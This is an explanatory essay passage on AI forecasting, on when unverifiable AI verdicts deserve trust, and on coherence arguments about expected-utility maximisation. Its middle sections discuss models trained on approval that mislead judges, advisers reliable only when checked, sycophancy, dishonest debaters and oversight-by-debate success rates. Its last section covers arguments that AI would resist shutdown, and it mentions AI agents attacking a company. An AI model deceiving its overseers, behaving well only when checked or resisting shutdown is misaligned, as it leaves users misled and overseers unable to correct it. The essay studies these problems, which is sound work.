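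Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about much else, but he has found no decisive argument against this prediction. In July 2026 he expected another year of results to give a good idea of whether it was right, and two years to settle it. The comparison may get harder to interpret because the best human forecasters increasingly use AI for their research. If people with AI assistants match AI alone, that won't show how well people could do without AI.

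### What would happen if

Many contested questions are about what a policy would do, and it is unclear how well success in these contests carries over to them. Alexander talked to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute before writing about this on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026. He accepted that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but he described several other kinds of question on which nobody has shown this.

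A conditional forecast estimates the chance of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a certain party wins the next election. About a year earlier, the Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions. They did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the condition. The researchers told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters. They were preparing a new test.

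Even a perfect conditional forecast doesn't show what causes what. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning in a weak economy and a 20% chance in a strong one. A recession follows in 70% of weak economies and 10% of strong ones, whoever wins. The correct forecast is a 58% chance of recession if the opposition wins and 22% if it loses. The election result doesn't affect the risk of recession in this example, but a voter might conclude from the forecast that the opposition causes recessions.

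To find the election's effect on the chance of recession, a forecaster has to hold the earlier state of the economy fixed and compare the two results. The chance of recession is 70% with either result if the economy was weak, and 10% with either result if it was strong. A real forecaster would also need to hold many other factors fixed. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which no human forecaster would work through but an AI could, with some extra computation. At least one company already offers something similar, according to Alexander, but there are no studies of how well it works. The method also fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters.

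Causal forecasts are hard to test because events such as elections happen only once. The Institute plans to avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization in which players build rival nations. Testers can save a game and replay it from the same point as often as they like.

Suppose the Romans are one of the nations in a saved game. An ordinary question might be whether they will be the richest nation a hundred turns later. The testers can replay the game many times and count how often that happens. For a conditional question, they can count only the replays in which the Romans chose to go to war. A high figure wouldn't show that war had made the Romans rich, because they may tend to go to war when they are already strong. For the causal question, the testers load the same saved game, make the Romans declare war, change nothing else and count again. If the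 Romans end up richest in 50% of the replays without this change and 35% with it, declaring war reduced their chances by 15 percentage points. An AI forecaster that understands the difference between conditional and causal questions should predict all these figures.

Alexander thinks the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions could be similar in the game Freeciv and the real world, even though the real world is much harder to forecast. If so, Freeciv would give at least a first estimate of the real-world drop. Researchers would still learn little from the test about questions where people don't know which factors matter, because the game's rules fix those factors in advance.

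### Unusual and distant events

Both human superforecasters and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year. Alexander counts this forecast among their failures.

He reports two explanations. The first is that progress in one area of AI tends to go with progress in others, so a long list of bad forecasts may amount to a single mistake about how fast AI is advancing overall, and even good forecasters make some mistakes. The second is that their usual method may not suit the subject. Good forecasters normally work out how often something has happened before and then adjust a little for present circumstances. Metaculus's standard instructions for its own bots include a reminder that the world changes slowly most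 of the time. This is good advice for most questions, but it will mislead a forecaster about anything changing unusually fast.

Changing the instructions doesn't seem to help. The Institute's researchers told Alexander that if someone asks an AI forecaster to assume fast AI progress, it raises its probabilities on every question about AI without working out what the assumption implies for each.

Researchers can't wait decades to score long-range forecasts. The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months ahead. A study has examined forecasts over twenty-five years, but the forecasters were human. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks that people still do better than AI over periods of years, though capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

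In July, Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It read roughly 200 sources and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three probably used similar methods and much of the same information. If those methods fail for long-range forecasts, all three would be wrong.

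The public can already ask AI forecasters about events very different from any in the contests. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes how he and a Metaculus employee asked the site's Autocast tool whether AI would kill 80% of humanity by 2100.

Longer contests will test part of this range. Metaculus also hosts a year-long contest with Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. *Open Thread 419* reports that the best bot came ninth out of 2,975 entrants in 2025. *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announced that AI systems can also enter the next one. Every question in that contest should have an answer by the end of 2027.

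### Disputes about the past

Some skills that win forecasting contests should also help with disputes about past events. A system that can read hundreds of sources in several languages may find a document that historians or investigators have missed. It can also check how often similar events have happened, such as how many earlier epidemics began with an animal in a market.

But developers improve AI forecasters by comparing their answers with what happened, which may never be possible in a dispute about the past. The forecaster may also have no market price to start from, or only one that reflects the same disagreement. For example, faster research wouldn't have settled Wilf and Miller's disagreement about the COVID-19 cases at the Wuhan market unless it turned up something new.

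In such a dispute, a forecaster can predict what other people will find or believe, which is a question that will have an answer. Alexander did this when he bet on what superforecasters would think about the laboratory leak, and he won without anybody finding out where the virus came from.

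## When a verdict that cannot be checked deserves trust

A mind can be right about a disputed question without anyone else being able to tell. A superintelligence might correctly conclude that Richard III did not order his nephews' deaths, but historians would learn little from its verdict unless they had some reason to believe it.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people can quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and see that they work. A weak judge can therefore sometimes verify the answer of a much stronger mind. How well this works depends on what the judge has to go on. From easiest to hardest to check:

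1. Formal proof. A computer can check each step of the proof, and neither the computer nor its owner has to understand the idea behind it.
2. Experiment. If the stronger mind predicts that a compound will kill a certain bacterium, a technician can try it without following the reasoning. This takes time, and a single success may be luck.
3. Track record. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2040, but people can check the forecaster's earlier predictions.
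4. Argument alone. The judge has only the stronger mind's reasons and has to decide whether they are good. Many disputes about the past are like this.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by a model it had not released. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. For the rest, mathematicians have to read the argument and look for mistakes.

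Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October and revised fourteen more, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Nobody knows how many of the other manuscripts an expert has read closely, so the three withdrawals out of 722 cannot be treated as an error rate of 0.4%.

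The manuscripts can be slow to read. One claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that nobody had yet verified the proof. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist whose work the result simplifies, said he did not know whether anyone understood it. Others have turned out to be simpler than they looked. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University condensed one 49-page argument to half a page.

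Lean can check whether a proof is correct far faster than human readers can. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified it within a day. A small program called the kernel does Lean's checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Mathematicians therefore have excellent grounds for believing the result, although the Oxford mathematician James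 Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement written in the file. People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean's library already contained a version that experts had reviewed. It was harder in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether standard equations for fluid flow can break down. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the solution seemed to qualify for the problem's million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole.

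A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. A user wanted to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the user incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When the user asked ChatGPT to put the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. That proof established the claim, but the user's argument was still wrong.

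Bastounis and his colleagues found similar mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. For example, one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). If so, the answer is right, but the paper's explanation needs the same human review as any other.

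Few disputed factual questions allow a certificate of this kind. Lean could confirm that Peter Miller multiplied his likelihood ratios correctly in the COVID-19 debate, but not that a leaked virus had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing at the market.

### A record of 95 out of 100

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had also proved a major result about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists but did not release it. Until the proof is released, outsiders have little except the model's earlier results by which to judge the claim.

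Suppose that an adviser has answered 100 questions that people could check, and got 89 of the 90 easy ones and 6 of the 10 hard ones right. Somebody now asks it a hard question that nobody can check. Its answer is better given a 60% chance of being right than a 95% chance, because using the adviser's overall success rate assumes that the new question resembles the old ones, which were mostly easy.

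The adviser's accuracy may also depend on whether people can check its answers. One adviser might be right 95% of the time on all questions, while another is right 95% of the time when people can catch its mistakes and 55% of the time when they can't. Both are equally likely to get 95 out of 100 checkable questions right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and that score doesn't help tell them apart. Someone who started out thinking the two kinds equally probable should therefore expect 75% accuracy on questions that nobody can check.

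Training on human approval could produce the second kind of adviser. Suppose people approve of a true answer 80% of the time, because some true answers are unwelcome or hard to follow, and approve of a convincing false answer whenever they miss the mistake. Training then favours true answers on a subject where people catch 95% of mistakes, since they approve of only 5% of false answers, but it favours convincing false ones where people catch 10% and approve of the other 90%. Sycophancy is the best-known result, and it doesn't require an intention to deceive.

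In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers. The training made people more likely to approve of the answers but did not make the models better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems.

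Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model on the answers of a much weaker one, including its mistakes. The strong model usually became more accurate than the weak one, apparently because it could already do the task to some extent and did not simply copy the errors. But the method worked poorly for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task close to the one that matters here.

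An examiner can ask questions that look uncheckable but aren't, which partly tests whether an adviser is reliable when nobody can check its answers. A historian, for example, might ask about a letter that an archive has not yet published. Accuracy on these questions is much better evidence of that reliability than accuracy on obviously checkable ones, provided the adviser can't tell them from questions that really are uncheckable. The method can't cover questions whose answers nobody knows.

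### Debate before a weaker judge

A second adviser might help a judge who has only arguments to go on. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge decides between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

To test this, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and their quotations, which software checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. When weaker models acted as judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48% to 76%. Judges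 also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

A judge who knows nothing about the story would benefit from almost any informed help, so it is fairer to compare debate with a single adviser who may be wrong. Michael and colleagues made that comparison using human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after questioning one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

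Debate also failed to help people answer hard reading questions in a study by Parrish and colleagues (2022), where each side gave one argument and one reply. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming, and debate beat a single adviser on all of them. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it often did about as well answering alone. Much of the benefit of debate in the story experiments therefore probably came from the quotations, which a judge could trust without being able to follow a difficult argument.

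A dishonest debater can also exploit complexity. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described long arguments with a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and each seems 99% certain. If the doubts are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, but any step she challenges will seem 99% certain. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a form of debate that provably avoids this problem in some cases, as long as the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probability of each step.

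Rahman and colleagues came closest to a real public controversy in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it after either a debate between two AI systems or a conversation with one. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall, 15% among people with mainstream views and 5% among the sceptics. The researchers had to choose claims with accepted answers so that they could score the judges, but a judge most needs help with claims that have no accepted answer.

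It is uncertain how well debate would work with a much weaker judge. Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated from smaller contests that oversight by debate would succeed about 52% of the time against a system 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, and less often against even stronger systems. For three other kinds of oversight game, the estimated success rates at the same 400-point gap were 9% to 14%.

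### Why a convincing argument may prove little

AI systems can already argue better than most people. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a June 2026 preprint, that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money.

Bayes' rule shows why people should be more cautious about being convinced by a brilliant speaker. Suppose an ordinary speaker convinces a listener of a true claim 80% of the time and of a false one 20% of the time. If the listener is convinced, the likelihood ratio in favour of the claim is 4. Now suppose a brilliant speaker succeeds 99% of the time with true claims and 95% with false ones. The ratio falls to about 1.04, so the listener's being convinced is almost no evidence that the claim is true. The speaker may still be right and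 honest, but the listener can't judge that from being convinced.

Experiments suggest that AI can both weaken and strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a model talk with people and argue against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues (2026) told a model to argue for conspiracy theories, and it raised belief about as much as arguing against them lowered it.

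In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Models persuaded best when they packed their messages with factual claims, and additional training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%.

This seems to conflict with Khan's finding that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. But in that experiment, both sides became more persuasive at the same time, and the side defending the true answer had better quotations to choose from. A single persuasive adviser faces no opponent, and a busy listener checks few of its claims.

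### Whether to replace one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that when a person has good grounds to think an authority is usually right, the authority's belief should replace the person's own reasons on the question, not merely add to them. This applies when the person is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. Zagzebski adapts the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority.

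Suppose an adviser answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a user answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 questions, they will disagree on about 320. The adviser will be right on about 285 of those and the user on about 35, so each time the user overrules the adviser, she has only an 11% chance of being right. Even if she overrules it only when her own reasons seem especially good, she has to judge those reasons with the same abilities that make her less reliable.

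Other philosophers treat the authority's belief as one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one. On that view, the user should still side with the adviser, but her own opinion should affect her confidence. She should be 98% confident when they agree and 89% confident when they disagree. Someone who had set her own reasons aside would be 95% confident in both cases. The view also easily handles evidence that only the user has. If the adviser concludes from travel records that a man was in Paris on Tuesday, but the user had dinner with him in London that evening, she should trust her memory. But if the adviser has already considered her reasons, adjusting her confidence for them would count them twice, the same mistake as the detective who counted the witness's friends.

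Jennifer Lackey objects in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) that someone who has set aside all her own reasons has no grounds left for rejecting an authority's outrageous claim. A defender of Zagzebski can reply that an outrageous claim is a reason to stop treating the source as an authority. That reply works for obviously wrong claims, but an AI system trained on approval would be more likely to make mistakes that seem reasonable, and neither view protects a user who cannot recognise them.

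Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. Rico Hauswald defends the possibility in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) against the objection that such systems have no beliefs or intentions. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that expertise requires understanding, which they think AI lacks however accurate it is, but they allow that a person and an AI system might together count as an expert. Alpöge and Claude are an awkward case, because Alpöge admits in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* that his account of Claude's part of the argument "might make zero sense". But mathematicians did not have to treat either of them as an authority, because they could run the checker.

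### Whether a correct verdict would end a dispute

The Riemann hypothesis went from open problem to accepted theorem in a day because mathematicians already agreed on what would count as a proof. People in public disputes often have no such agreement. Scientists reached a well-supported verdict long ago that humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor, but many people still reject it, and hearing the same verdict from a machine might not change their minds.

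MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI systems could earn trust through a strong record of predictions, and that people might then extend this trust to controversial subjects. *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, a newsletter essay, objects that a record takes time to build, and that people whose worldview is under threat may distrust even a perfect one. Its author has only 30% confidence in the essay's specific claims. A reader replied that people already rely on others for most of what they know, and get things right when mistakes would harm them. Hardly anyone is wrong about which side of the road to drive on, but being wrong about the age of the Earth need not harm anyone. If that is right, a trusted AI would settle practical disputes sooner than political ones, because a single voter's mistake has almost no effect on the result.

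On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes a more limited role for AI verdicts. Companies now train chatbots to avoid taking sides, and he worries that people will hand more and more of their thinking to systems that may not form beliefs on the most important questions. He suggests that AI forecasters could supply opinions, because developers can choose the method that predicts best in tests rather than the one whose politics they like. If asked how to vote, such a system might estimate the chance of a recession under each candidate, but it would leave the voter to decide which future was better.

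Alexander himself doubts that better forecasts would change public debate much, because many well-informed people already repeat claims that a chatbot would quickly correct. When he asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which he hopes for, they gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside their competence, and admitted that it looked bad to reject their advice the first time it challenged his worldview. His reason may be sound, but people on any side of a dispute could use it to reject a forecast they dislike.

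### When AI systems disagree

AI systems can also contradict one another. Superinteressante's *"Matematicalipse"?* republished an article in which the mathematician Melissa Lee describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about a prominent result from the company's October release. Its reply called the result a serious hallucination. Either the unreleased model that produced the result had made a bad mistake, or GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to follow a correct proof, and a reader who couldn't follow the proof couldn't tell which.

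A Lean proof could settle that disagreement. For forecasts, Alexander suggests prediction markets. He expects good forecasters to become more alike over time, but a company or government might bias its own system, or the training text might bias it by accident. If the systems bet against one another, the most accurate should win money from the others, and people could use the market price without trusting any one system. But a bet on whether Richard III was guilty might never pay out.

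Disagreement between two systems can show that they are less reliable on contested questions than on checkable ones, even when nobody knows the answers. If each has been right on 95% of checkable yes-or-no questions, but they disagree on 40% of a set of contested ones, their average accuracy on the contested set cannot be above 80%, because exactly one of them is wrong each time they disagree. People can find this out without settling any of the disputes. Disagreement on only 5% would not show as clearly that both were usually right, because two systems that learned from similar text and similar human approval may make the same mistakes.

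## Whether consistency requires maximising expected utility

Many people who expect advanced AI to be purely logical think it would find that its inconsistencies worked against it and remove them. They usually use "purely logical" in the economist's sense of maximising expected utility, which means that all of the AI's choices would fit one fixed scale of value. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences fit that description. Researchers still disagree about whether an advanced AI would have such preferences.

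### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries. A lottery, in their sense, is any set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, so a certain outcome also counts as one. They used four axioms:

1. Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or values them exactly equally.
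2. Transitivity. If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence. If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 25% chance of A to a 25% chance of B, as long as the other 75% brings the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
4. Continuity. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when A is likely enough, and worse than B when A is unlikely enough. So no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

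Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a way to give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Utilities come from the agent's own preferences. Suppose an agent likes a holiday best, a concert less, and getting nothing least. We can set the utility of the holiday at 1 and of getting nothing at 0. If the agent is indifferent between the concert and a 30% chance of the holiday, the concert has a utility of 0.3. A 50% chance of the concert then has an expected utility of 0.15, so the agent must prefer a 20% chance of the holiday, which has an expected utility of 0.2.

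Utility doesn't have to be proportional to money. An agent whose utility is the square root of its winnings prefers a certain $4, which has a utility of 2, to a 50% chance of $10, which has an expected utility of about 1.58. This caution is consistent with the axioms.

People often break these axioms. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that most people preferred a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. But most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the same as the first, except that both chances of winning are divided by four. By the independence axiom, anyone who prefers the guaranteed 3,000 should also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000.

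### The money pump

The theorem doesn't explain why an agent should mind breaking an axiom. The usual explanation is that somebody could take its money.

Suppose a renter compares three flats on rent, size and commute, and prefers whichever of two flats wins on more counts:

| | Rent | Size | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Flat B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Flat C | Worst | Middle | Best |

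A renter prefers flat A to flat B because A has a lower rent and a better commute. She prefers B to C for its rent and size, and C to A for its size and commute. She has reserved A, and she pays a letting agent a dollar to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She now has the same flat as before and is three dollars poorer. If nothing changes, she will pay for another round. Philosophers call this a money pump.

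Breaking the independence axiom can also cost money. Somebody with the preferences that Kahneman and Tversky found might hold a ticket with a 25% chance of winning 3,000 pounds. He pays a pound to exchange it for a 20% chance of 4,000. The organisers hold the draw in two stages, with a 25% chance of reaching the final and then an 80% chance of winning the 4,000. If he reaches the final, he pays another pound to exchange his 80% chance for a certain 3,000. He has then spent two pounds to get what his first ticket would have given him. If he doesn't reach the final, he has spent one pound for nothing. He could avoid this by foreseeing the second exchange and refusing the first.

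Inconsistent beliefs can be costly in the same way. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Together the two tickets cost $1.20 and always pay $1. But consistent beliefs can still be wrong, as an astrologer's often are.

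### From the money pump to advanced AI

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a system whose preferences do not fit a utility function has "vulnerabilities", which make it lose resources without any benefit. An AI that could examine and rewrite itself would have good reason to repair them.

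Yudkowsky developed the argument further in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which begins by asking why an AI should care that expected utility is popular with academics. He answers that many separate theorems lead to the same structure, and that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit it must be defeating its own purposes somewhere, like someone who pays a cent to flip a switch and another to flip it back. People would also be unlikely to catch a superintelligence making such a mistake, because it could have noticed it first.

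This argument matters because people who accept it often go on to say that an expected-utility maximiser would gather resources and resist being switched off, since both help with almost any goal.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that the theorem alone can't support such predictions. Imagine a robot that lies on the ground and twitches at random. Its utility function could be:

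U(history, action) = 1 if the robot takes that action after that history, and 0 otherwise

Whatever the robot does, it gets the highest possible score, so it is an expected-utility maximiser. Yet it doesn't gather resources or resist anything. The same method works for any behaviour, including the renter's, if she is allowed to want that exact series of swaps. People sometimes do want a whole series of events. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started, but the airline hasn't exploited her.

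Shah also asked what the theorem would amount to without uncertainty. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and if an agent's preferences are transitive, a single ranked list can replace all 45 comparisons. Utilities summarise preferences over lotteries in the same way. They are a convenient description, but they don't reveal what an agent prefers. Shah thinks people may well build AI that pursues goals, but he argues that the reasons to expect this come from facts about people and training, not from the theorem.

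One reply is that utilities do restrict behaviour if they apply only to how the world ends up. Suppose a delivery robot can finish its day at the depot or the harbour. It spends extra fuel to finish at the depot when it starts from the station, but spends extra fuel to finish at the harbour when it starts from the market. If its utility depends only on its final location and remaining fuel, these choices are inconsistent. In the LessWrong post *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a result of this general kind for a deliberately simple world.

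But somebody still has to show that an AI would care only about how the world ends up. Most people don't, since they care whether they earned their money or stole it, even if the bank balance is the same.

In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between consistency and pursuing goals. Simplicity may provide such a connection. The twitching robot's utility function has to list the right twitch for every possible history, so it is no shorter than a list of everything the robot does, and nobody could use it to predict the next twitch. But "it wants to win" is a short description of a chess program, and it helps predict moves in new positions. Calling something an expected-utility maximiser is informative when a simple utility function fits a lot of complicated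 behaviour.

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in a 2026 comment, writing that Shah's objection missed how the argument works in practice. Developers train AI systems by grading the results they achieve, and a system that goes round in circles gets poor grades, so he expected training to remove strange preferences for whole histories. He cited the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example. Those agents were certainly pursuing a result, but that doesn't show that all their preferences fit on one scale. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's argument was reasonable but had two parts, because the theorems apply only after training has made an AI care about results. Shah had claimed only that the theorems can't show by themselves that an AI will care about results.

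### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further than Shah in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Omohundro and Yudkowsky needed a theorem showing that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will in some situation pursue a dominated strategy, and Thornley argued that no such theorem exists. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

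Thornley reviewed the theorems people usually cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem includes no claim about losses. The argument about betting on rain concerns beliefs and puts no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it shows that any agent that avoids dominated strategies acts as if it were maximising expected utility. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

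Thornley doubts completeness more than any other axiom. An agent can lack a preference between two things without valuing them equally. Someone choosing between two identical piles of ten dollars is indifferent, and adding a dollar to either pile would make them prefer that pile. Now suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If a dollar were added to the egg, she might still have no preference. In that case she can't value the egg and the album equally, because if she did, she would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and no single scale can represent it.

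A gap in her preferences seems to make her easy to exploit. She has the egg and a dollar. Somebody offers her the album in exchange for both, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer what she has to the album. He then offers her the egg alone for the album, and she may accept that too, which leaves her with the egg she started with and a dollar less.

However, her preferences don't require her to make both trades. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She would then refuse the egg alone, because she has already given up the egg with the dollar, and keep the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg to the album. The renter can also escape her money pump by refusing a swap, but she would have to turn down a flat she prefers to her own.

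Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided the agent knows in advance what it will be offered and its preferences contain no cycles or similar faults. The rule could force this only if it excluded some option and left the agent with a worse one. But the excluded option is itself worse than something the agent turned down earlier, so everything on offer at that point would be worse than what it had turned down. An agent that planned ahead would have foreseen this and taken the better option at the start.

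In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a money pump that forces an agent with gaps in its preferences to lose. It assumes that a rational choice should depend only on the options still available, so taking the egg alone can't be wrong just because the egg with a dollar was available earlier. Thornley replies that an AI can take its past choices into account. His reply also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume complete preferences.

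### Thornley's critics

Many readers objected to Thornley's title. One compared it to saying there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the existing ones make assumptions. Shah thought Thornley was defining "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and gave a short proof that an agent nobody can pump for money can't have cyclical preferences. Thornley accepted the proof, but pointed out that avoiding cycles is a much weaker requirement than maximising expected utility.

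Yudkowsky argued that if an agent has no preference between two things, he could swap them in whichever direction completed his money pump, and the agent wouldn't object. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule would object. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that avoided dominated strategies without acting as if it were maximising expected utility. Thornley described one only in the abstract, as an arbitrarily powerful agent with a preferential gap between two of its options.

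Charlie Steiner raised a harder problem. A woman who gives up the egg and a dollar for the album, then refuses to trade it back for the egg alone, acts as if the album were worth more than the egg. After enough such choices, an observer might no longer be able to tell her from someone with complete preferences. If so, the gaps in an AI's preferences could gradually stop affecting what it does, although the scale it seemed to follow would depend on the order in which people had made their offers.

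Thornley's rule also gives bad results after unexpected events. Suppose she takes the album and damp then ruins it. Somebody offers her the egg in exchange for the ruined album. She would obviously be better off accepting, but the rule excludes the egg alone because it is worse than the egg with a dollar. The rule excludes keeping the ruined album for the same reason. Thornley says that losses caused by ignorance of future offers don't show that anything is wrong with an agent's preferences. That is fair, but every real agent doesn't know most of its future offers, and a rule for real agents would need exceptions that his proof doesn't cover.

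The critics have therefore shown that incomplete preferences are awkward, but not that a capable agent can't have them. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley has since proposed building AI systems whose incomplete preferences leave them unconcerned about whether somebody switches them off. If developers can do this without making the systems useless, they will be able to choose to leave completeness out.

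### A pressure towards consistency

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the whole argument. As Harris summarises it, people could predict the behaviour of future AI if three claims were true: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and people can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do. Bales argues that all three are false, though he thinks that seeing why they fail helps researchers understand how to model advanced AI. Thornley's agent with gaps is a problem for the second claim, and Shah's twitching robot for the third.

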